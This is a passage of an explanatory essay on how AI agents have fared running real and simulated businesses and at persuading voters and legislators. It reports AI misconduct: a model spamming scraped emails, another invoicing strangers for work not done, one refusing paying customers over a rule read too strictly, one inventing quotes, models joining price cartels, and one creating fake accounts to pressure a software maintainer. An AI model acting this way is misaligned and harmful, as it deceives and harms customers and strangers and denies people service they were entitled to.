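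In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done. The invoices came to more than $12,000 before the researchers cancelled them. Another model chose to do nothing for over 40 hours in a row.

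In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, some of the best models of late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each thought up and launched five businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and the means to build a website and take payments. It could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

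| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one whose request for a Santa Claus actor it could have filled in time.

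Fable 5.2 came closer to a working business than the ranking suggests. It sold same-day printed funeral programmes and reports that builders need for energy permits. All eleven sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's rate implies about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640, nearly covering the roughly $1,710 that its five businesses spent. This assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, and a three-day-old website may not have earned as much trust as a typical business. Few human founders make a profit in 77 hours either, though Andon Labs did not test a group of them for comparison.

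### Work done to somebody else's brief

AI systems do much better when a person has already decided what is needed. OpenAI's GDPval test, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals supply tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan, and other professionals compare the AI's version with an expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons, and much stronger models have appeared since.

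The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, such as an architectural design or an animated film, which took people about 29 hours on average. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. DoNews reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on "remote occupational tasks", up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. This is probably the same index, and if so, the share of projects AI could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

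Unlike a freelancer, who starts with a client and a brief, a chief executive has to find the client and decide what is worth making. Fable 5.2 could write the permit report but had trouble getting builders to order it. Mistakes in running a business can also be harder to reverse, since a manufacturer can't return a factory the way a client can return a bad report. In a 2025 discussion with Cotra, Narayanan said he thought the consequences of errors explained much of the difference between what AI agents did well and badly. He found a tool that researches a topic and writes a report more useful than one that went shopping.

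### The same models in simulated and real businesses

Several models, or close relatives of them, have now run both kinds of business.

| Model | In simulation | With real money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 | 3.5 made a profit in most runs | 3.7 lost money in the office shop |
| Grok 4.5 | Turned $500 into $3,887 | No revenue in 72 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Turned $500 into $9,619 | No new revenue in 24 hours |
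| GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra | 6 turned $500 into $15,515 | 6.2 made no sales in 77 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12th place | 11 sales, but lost money |

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the simulated businesses ran for a year and most of the real ones ran for a few days. Even a simulated vending machine loses money on its first day, when the AI buys stock it hasn't sold yet. But the simulated businesses did better in every row, and the trials suggest several reasons.

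In the simulation, people walk past the vending machine every day, and a fixed formula determines how many of them buy a can of cola at a given price. An AI can discover the formula by changing prices and watching sales. The start-ups, by contrast, had to work out who might want their product and how to reach them, and GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its day on this. A policy that works well with one set of customers may work poorly with another, which is consistent with the simulation lemma.

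Real customers also bargain and deceive in ways that nobody thought to simulate. Andon Labs drew on experience with its own machines when it included dishonest suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2, but it could hardly have foreseen a fake election for chief executive. Suppliers, however, were easier to deal with in the first office shop than in the simulation, where they were the hardest part for some models. The shop's suppliers were friendly Andon Labs employees, and Claudius still lost money.

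Luna sees its shop through photographs and messages, so a clerk on the sales floor knows things about the customers that Luna doesn't. Memory is a difficulty in both settings. The full history of the office shop would not fit into Claudius's working memory, so Claudius had to rely on its own notes, and it went back to offering discounts. Vending-Bench 2 has better tools for notes and reminders, and the best models use them at a steady rate all year.

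### Mistakes that newer models no longer make

The best models no longer seem to fail partway through long runs, as every leading model sometimes did in early 2025. Andon Labs finds no decline in their performance over the simulated year. Anthropic's shop no longer routinely sells goods below cost, although better tools probably contributed as much to this as better models.

Anthropic blamed many of Claudius's losses on its training to be helpful, which made it treat customers as a friend would. Opus 5.5 showed the opposite fault in the September simulations, where it refused customers refunds and invented quotes to get better prices. It makes more money, but a supplier would have good reason not to trust it, and an AI chief executive would have to build trust from nothing.

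Other problems have persisted into the second half of 2026. Luna forgot a rule it had written, much as Claudius forgot that it had abolished discounts. GPT-6.2 Astra followed the wording of a rule but not its purpose. None of the models in the start-up trials was good at finding customers. In 2025 Cotra suspected that such unreliability came from one or two missing abilities, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from little data, and that fixing those might eliminate most of the failures together. Narayanan thought gradual improvement was more likely. The trials so far fit either view, since some failures have disappeared within 18 months and others have hardly changed.

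Pretraining had exposed all of these systems to writing about retail. Anthropic did not train Claudius to be a shopkeeper in either phase, but Fable 5.2 had read the paper describing its test, and any of the newer models may have practised in similar training environments. So a good result can't prove that an AI succeeded without practice.

The trials provide some evidence about learning on the job. Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. The office shop improved because Anthropic installed newer models and because its staff noticed what was going wrong and changed the tools and procedures. If the AI chief executive learned as Claudius did, the manufacturer would need a team of engineers to watch it and rewrite its instructions. This doesn't refute Davidson, who expects a learning algorithm much better than today's, but that algorithm would have to find and correct the kinds of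 problems that Anthropic's staff handled.

### If every rival has the same AI

Even an AI that overcame all these problems might not make its company unusually successful. As Narayanan objected, a firm gains no edge if all its rivals can use copies of the same AI. In 2025, he doubted that a general ability to run companies successfully was theoretically possible.

A simple model of competition makes the point clearer. Suppose that $n$ firms share a market in proportion to how well each is run. If firm $i$ is run with skill $a_i$, its share is

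$$s_i=\frac{a_i}{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_n}.$$

Ten equally skilled firms would each get 10% of the market. If all of them adopted an AI that made them five times as good, each would still get 10%, as Narayanan would expect, though customers would probably benefit from lower prices and better products.

If one firm refuses the AI, its share falls from 10% to 1 in 46, or about 2%. Cotra compares the rising standard to programming, where AI takes over whatever problems it can solve and leaves people with the rest. She replied to Narayanan that people might have to leave the main decisions to AI to keep up, and remain chief executives in name only. In Barak and Edelman's comparison of two firms, the human chief executive would then have to follow her AI advisers or lose.

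Narayanan agreed that the world is heading that way but was not sure that it was a safety risk. He pointed out that nobody could run a competitive company today without the internet, and he expected the change to take decades, with people's jobs shifting towards whatever AI could not yet do. But the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. If ten rival manufacturers all follow the same model's advice, none has an advantage over the others, but one model is making the main decisions for a whole industry.

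Rival copies might also cooperate. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several AIs run vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, so developers can apparently change this behaviour between models.

Narayanan's objection does not apply to a market in which one firm has a much stronger AI than the others. In the model above, a firm that is five times as good as each of its nine rivals gets 36% of the market, and one that is 100 times as good gets 92%. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 played four games against one another in the arena, which provides a small test of this formula. Using their scores when playing alone as the measure of skill, the formula gives them 42%, 31% and 27% of the money at the end, and they actually had 40%, 30%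 and 30%. Competition left all three with less money, 22% less in total, but GPT-6 Sol, the best model, stayed well ahead and won three of the four games.

A real lead would also depend on capital, customers and reputation, and a rival with a weaker AI might have plenty of all three. The lead would have to last as well. On Vending-Bench 2, Chinese models are only about 111 days behind Western ones, and a manufacturer whose customers renew their contracts once a year could not do much with a lead that short. Cotra fears that one company might use its best systems mainly to build better ones and release little in the meantime, which could make the gap much larger. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because a company that kept its AI to itself would also keep it from the real work it has to learn from.

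## How AI systems have done at influencing voters and legislators

An AI shopkeeper can set its own prices, but an AI lobbyist has no vote and can only achieve things by influencing how other people use theirs. Language models have become very good at one part of this work, changing a stranger's mind about a political issue in a written conversation. How much that would help the lobbyist depends on how bills become law.

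### How lobbyists influence a bill

A lobbyist can help or obstruct a bill at every stage in the US Congress. Suppose the lobbyist's client makes heat pumps and wants a tax credit for people who install them. A member has to introduce the bill. It then goes to a committee, where most bills fail because nobody schedules a vote on them. If the committee takes it up, members propose amendments and their staff argue over single words. Party leaders later decide whether the whole chamber will vote on it, and the other chamber has to pass it too.

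*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbyists as giving policy information, political intelligence and free labour to selected legislators, usually ones who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or persuading opponents. For example, a member who supports a tax credit may have a small staff and forty other causes. If a lobbyist drafts the bill, estimates its cost and works out who might vote for it, the member can do much more to advance it.

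If this account is right, an AI could be an effective lobbyist, because much of the subsidy is text and analysis. Other means of influence depend more on standing and relationships.

| Means of influence | What text and reasoning can supply | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Bills, amendments, legal analysis | A legislator to introduce them |
| Information and staff work | Briefings, cost estimates, answers to objections | An ally who trusts the work |
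| Access | A good reason for a meeting | Someone whose calls legislators return |
| Money | Advice on where to spend it | Donors and a lawful way to give |
| Public pressure | Messages to voters | Constituents who care enough to act |
| Timing | Drafts ready in advance, constant monitoring | An event that creates an opening |

An AI would have an unusual advantage in timing. Political openings can appear suddenly, as when Kennedy's death helped Johnson pass the Civil Rights Act, and an AI could keep a thousand bills ready for events that might never happen. Learning what legislators privately think would be harder. The AI could read every speech a committee member has given, but she probably shares her doubts about a bill only with people she trusts, in conversations that nobody writes down.

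### What clients pay lobbyists for

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found evidence that clients pay American federal lobbyists for both their contacts and their knowledge. When a politician moves to a new committee, the lobbyists connected to that politician tend to switch to the new committee's subjects, so a lobbyist who worked on farming last year may work on banking this year. Other lobbyists are experts whom politicians of both parties listen to. But clients paid a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

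In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. The lobbyists still had the same knowledge of subjects such as tax law, so the drop is hard to explain by anything except the lost connection.

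The other 76% shouldn't all be credited to expertise, since most lobbyists know more than one politician. Fees also depend on scarcity, not just usefulness. Many people can write a good briefing on heat pumps, but few can get a committee chair on the phone. If AI made briefings almost free, clients might pay even more for that access.

An AI could earn some standing with a legislative office by subsidizing its work. An office that received accurate vote counts and clean drafts from the same source for two years would have good reason to keep listening to it. But the office would need those two years to find out that the vote counts were accurate, and a faster AI could not shorten that time.

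### How far a conversation moves political views

Researchers have tested persuading the public more than any other part of the job. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A typical version of the AI moved opinion 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

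Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In a study that *Nature* published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of this remained after a month. The effect was still larger than that of the average political advertisement. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the study.

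The effect was much larger, at more than ten points, when Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had presumably heard a great deal about Trump and very little about psychedelics policy. A tax credit for heat pumps is closer to psychedelics policy in this respect, so the lobbyist should find it easier to persuade voters.

### Why it worked, and what happened to the truth

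Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models different instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

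Personal tailoring added only 0.4 points, even when the model knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the popular idea that an AI could persuade people by finding each person's hidden weakness. But they may understate how much tailoring could help a lobbyist, because a legislator has more reason to listen to a point about a heat pump factory in their district than a voter has to listen to an argument based on their age.

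Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training after pretraining mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same scale differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion improved. Across 466,769 claims, 81% were mostly accurate, but when the researchers told the more persuasive GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more convincing. A plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model asked for dozens of facts runs out of good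 ones.

Someone taking an online survey never has to deal with the chatbot again, but a legislator who quoted a false figure at a hearing would remember that it came from the AI lobbyist. The lobbyist would therefore have to give up some of those extra claims.

### Did the skill come from practice?

Persuasion is a good test of whether an AI can do without practice, because the models in these experiments had not spent years canvassing voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people who had practised a great deal, including elite debaters. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight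 paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Relevant practice | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None in particular | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 text conversations each | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About nine years of competition | 8.3 |
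| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with feedback | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed | No extra training by the researchers | About 10 |
| AI at full speed | No extra training by the researchers | About 13 |

No individual human score in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average. The AI won largely because it wrote faster. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, but it was still as good as some of the best debaters in the world. Its advantage seems to have come from knowing a lot and typing quickly rather than from any special insight into people.

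The AI in the experiment did benefit indirectly from practice on human reactions. The instruction to supply facts came from the 2025 study, which had already shown what worked on tens of thousands of people. Developers also commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, which teaches the models a good deal about what readers find convincing.

In a more direct test, researchers in the 2025 study trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. Another model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the predictor picked the best. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models. A small open-source model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points. Training a model to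 imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference.

So practice on human reactions could partly make up for a lack of general ability, but it added little when that ability was already high. This practice was limited, since the AI could only choose among replies it would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning on millions of real conversations might produce techniques that these models never used.

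The people in the experiment didn't gain much from practice either. Coaching let the debaters study how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone and what the AI would have written instead, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. The canvassers, with their 10,000 conversations, did about as well as tournament players who had practised 13 times. The canvassers had presumably learned much of their skill in person, where a friendly face helps, and it may not have carried over to typing.

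For this one skill, persuasion by text, the evidence favours those who think general ability can replace practice. Reed argues that the written record of most jobs is commentary on the work. His objection is weakest here because written arguments are the work itself, and the internet contains an enormous number of them.

### From opinions to signatures

An AI lobbyist needs constituents who will act, for example by calling their representative. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign petitions. Their experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the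 petition. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. A mixture of all the techniques worked best. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that helping allies act is worthwhile. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and a legislator may care more about a constituent who drives to a town hall meeting.

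AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

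### When nobody has asked to be persuaded

All these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited American voters to use it for a month before the experiment began. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

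Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The hidden campaign failed partly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had seen a mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% never saw the message. Users whose habits gave the campaign the most chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more, so lack of exposure was not the only problem. A typical hidden conversation had about 54 words in passages that named basic income,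 compared with 212 in the open one.

Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could raise political topics more often or argue more forcefully, but Velez and colleagues point out that either change would make the campaign easier to detect. Their chatbot followed a deliberately cautious instruction and had no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might do better.

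### Letters, comments and bills

There is much less evidence on whether AI can influence legislators. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Reply rates for the two sets differed by just 2% overall and did not differ on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

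GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards, so writing a believable letter from a constituent is evidently not very hard. But replying to a letter takes little effort, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator voted differently. The tactic might also stop working, because letters influence legislators by showing that somebody cared enough to write. An office that suspects a machine wrote its letters will probably start to ignore the real ones too.

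In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had a GPT-3.5 model do some of a lobbyist's desk work. The model judged whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and was right 75.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time. The model released just before that one scored 52.2%. The GPT-3.5 model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors, though no legislator received them. Its first letter for a drug company warmly supported a bill to negotiate lower drug prices. It asked for changes that would suit the company only after Nay added that companies generally want to avoid regulation and increase their profits. A current model would probably not need that instruction.

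Officials have since received AI-written messages about real decisions. In 2025 the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas heaters, and the *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a campaign had used an AI-powered platform to generate them. The agency's board narrowly rejected the rules, but the rules had other powerful opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the comments contributed.

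AI has also drafted laws. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters, and revealed this only after the council had passed it unanimously. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write and amend its laws. In both places someone with authority had already decided to use the AI's text, but an AI lobbyist would still have to find an official willing to do so.

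### Borrowed names

People running covert influence campaigns have faced the same problem of standing. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to the news site The Record. The Russian operators had set up a false research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

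The campaigns spread most widely when they used the credibility of a research centre or a reporter. Comments from unknown accounts achieved almost nothing, though they were also very cheap to produce. But an article can reach many people without influencing them, and a claim that officials have to deny may not have convinced many people.

Humans directed those campaigns, but in October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had made fake accounts during one of the institute's tests to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute says this attempt at influence did no harm.

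### Slightly better, a million times over

An AI only slightly more persuasive than people could still have a large effect by holding far more conversations. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A million such conversations would take 117 people a year. An AI could hold them all in an evening, and each would need only about 1,900 words of output, which costs pennies.

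Small effects sometimes decide elections. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If hidden persuasion changes one vote in a hundred, as Velez and colleagues' uncertain estimate suggests, it could have changed about 60,000 votes there. But Velez and colleagues deliberately chose an easy subject, basic income, and views of presidential candidates are harder to change. Most elections are also decided by wider margins.

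A simple calculation shows why attention matters so much. Let $r$ be the share of voters who have the conversation, $e$ the immediate change in their opinion and $k$ the fraction of the change that lasts until election day. Average opinion then moves by

$$r\,e\,k.$$

Suppose a tenth of voters talk to the AI and it moves them by 13 points. If the election is that week and nearly all the change lasts, average opinion would move by 1.3 points. Human canvassers who moved people by 6.9 points could match this by reaching about twice as many voters. If the election is months away, average opinion would move by only about 0.2 points, because most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

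Getting a tenth of voters to have a long political conversation with a chatbot would be hard. Elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Distrust may reduce this share further, by leading people to stop using a chatbot they find biased. Distrust seems to do less to protect people who keep using the chatbot, because studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

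Rival persuaders cancel each other out only if they are about equally good and reach the same people. Two presidential campaigns using the same AI might come close to meeting these conditions. A fight over an obscure clause in a tax bill is less likely to meet them, because there may be nobody on the other side and most voters have no opinion to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that whoever builds the AI could decide which positions it will argue for, which would favor one side even if both campaigns used it. Outsiders could look for this bias by asking the AI the same questions repeatedly and comparing its answers, because persuasion has to appear in what the AI writes.

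The present evidence supports sceptics who doubt that AI can persuade the general public slowly and covertly. There is more reason to worry when a decision is close and few of the people making it have thought about the subject, especially if the AI can reach them shortly before they decide.

Reaching large numbers of people would help an AI much less when lobbying a legislative committee, where it may need to win over three undecided members. Those members have staff to check its claims, rival lobbyists to rebut them, and voting records to defend. Participants in the persuasion experiments had none of these, and they were paid to keep reading.

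## How fast the missing experience could be gathered, and what follows for risk

If the sceptics are right, no AI can learn inside a data centre how to run a company or pass a bill. The AI chief executive would then start at the manufacturer with wide reading but no experience, and would have to learn on the job. Whether its inexperience protects anyone depends on how long that learning takes, and estimates range from months to decades.

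### Three hundred years of experience in four months

In his Forethought essay, Davidson imagines that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. This would give AI about 300 years of experience of every job (1,000 people times a third of a year). He assumes that the whole world cooperates, and that a software intelligence explosion has already produced a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. He expects skills specific to one post to take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would. Chief executive of the manufacturer is one such post.

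Three hundred years spread over 1,000 people are not the same as 300 years in one life. Suppose each of $N$ people starts $r$ pieces of work a month, and each piece takes $L$ months to finish. If the recording lasts $W$ months, the number of pieces it captures from start to finish is

$$N\,r\,(W-L),$$

or none at all if $L$ is longer than $W$. With 1,000 salespeople who each begin four sales a month and take a month to close one, the AI would see 12,000 complete sales in four months. With 1,000 managers who each spend a year on a product launch, it would not see a single complete launch. About 333 launches would begin while the cameras were running, and 333 others would finish.

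The AI could still learn a lot from the fragments, just as someone visiting a town for a day can work out how people age by seeing residents of different ages. But it would have trouble telling which decisions at the start of a launch led to success at the end. Old emails, plans and accounts could link those decisions to their results. Most large companies keep years of these records, so an AI company would want them as well as the camera footage.

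### Why firms might refuse to share

Davidson is more confident that an AI could learn from firms' data than that firms would hand the data over. A firm's private data may keep it ahead of its rivals, and an AI trained on that data could end up working for them. AI companies that sell to businesses today win customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

Davidson thinks an AI company could buy the data. The resulting AI would be so valuable across the economy that the company could offer each firm more than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps in shares. Some chief executives might refuse because they like running their own business, and others might hold out for more. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he imagines three sandwich companies that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, of which the company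 that refused takes $4 because its data have become scarce. The two sellers share the other $1, down from the $2 they made between them before, so no two companies want to sell without the third. And if all three agree to sell for $3 each, any one of them could get $4 by backing out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

He has more faith in exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. Such a deal would protect the firm, but Davidson accepts that the AI would learn more slowly. The 300-year estimate depends on pooling the experience of 1,000 people. If the manufacturer has 40 salespeople, four months of recording would give its AI only 13 years of selling experience.

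Employees may also resist training their replacements, and a firm may not trust the AI company to keep its word. Davidson considers the law a weaker barrier. Firms already give sensitive data to cloud providers, an AI company could train the model on the firm's own computers, and AI could delete protected details from the records. He expects the law to cause real delay mainly in heavily regulated industries. In competitive industries, he argues, firms cannot delay adopting AI for long once a rival has done so. He guesses that AI will learn to do most of the work in those industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

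This argument is stronger for the manufacturer than for the lobbyist. A firm that refuses AI may lose customers to one that accepts it, but a senator loses nothing by refusing to record her private meetings, and her voters would probably approve.

### Twenty years of learning to drive

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI down far more than Davidson does. A company releases a product, learns from its failures and improves it before releasing it more widely. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving could increase with each new version. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so the loop may have to be repeated in each industry and, for complex work, in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any single breakthrough will let AI learn from few examples in every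 setting, but Davidson's estimate depends on an algorithm that can.

Tests on old records are a poor substitute for real use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even a product that works may take a long time to bring much benefit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories to suit electric power. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan does not expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

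Self-driving cars have made a lot of progress since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025. The table shows how many paid rides Waymo, the American market leader, has given each week, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* and FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*.

| Date | Rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
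| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The service grew tenfold in less than two years once the cars worked well enough, and by September it was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Growth in rides then seems to have slowed sharply. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer. Its staff had to help a car remotely about four times per 100 rides in California, where nearly half the miles carried no passenger. The service is also expensive to run.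 The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

Tesla has tried something closer to Davidson's plan. Cameras in millions of its customers' cars have recorded far more driving than 1,000 people could do in four months. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Waymo still drives seven times as many nationally. With today's learning algorithms, these recordings have evidently not been enough for Tesla to overtake a company with more driverless practice. Davidson could reply that he expects a much better algorithm, and that a teenager needs only about 20 hours at the wheel to learn to drive.

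A fast learner would still have to prove that it was safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. A robotaxi fleet that never killed anyone would need to drive about 250 million miles before statisticians could be 95% confident that its true death rate was lower. Waymo's cars drive about 6 million miles a week, so they would need almost ten months. A fleet ten times as large could do it in about one month, but a city would have to accept the cars before anyone knew how safe they were. We license teenagers after a short test because we know from millions of earlier teenagers how such drivers turn out. Similarly, the first AI chief executives might wait years for anyone to trust them, but their record could let later ones start work without that wait.

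Driving is an extreme case because mistakes can kill people, whereas nobody gets hurt if an AI shopkeeper orders too much soda. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that most office work is less dangerous than driving, but think mistakes there are still serious enough to slow learning.

Reed also expects delays of years. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. The first attempt would fail, researchers would need time to learn how to use this new kind of data, and these delays would add up to several years. In his own essay, Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with pointing out another problem. Work changes as firms adopt AI, so a job may have changed by the time an AI has learned it from recordings.

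### What more copies cannot speed up

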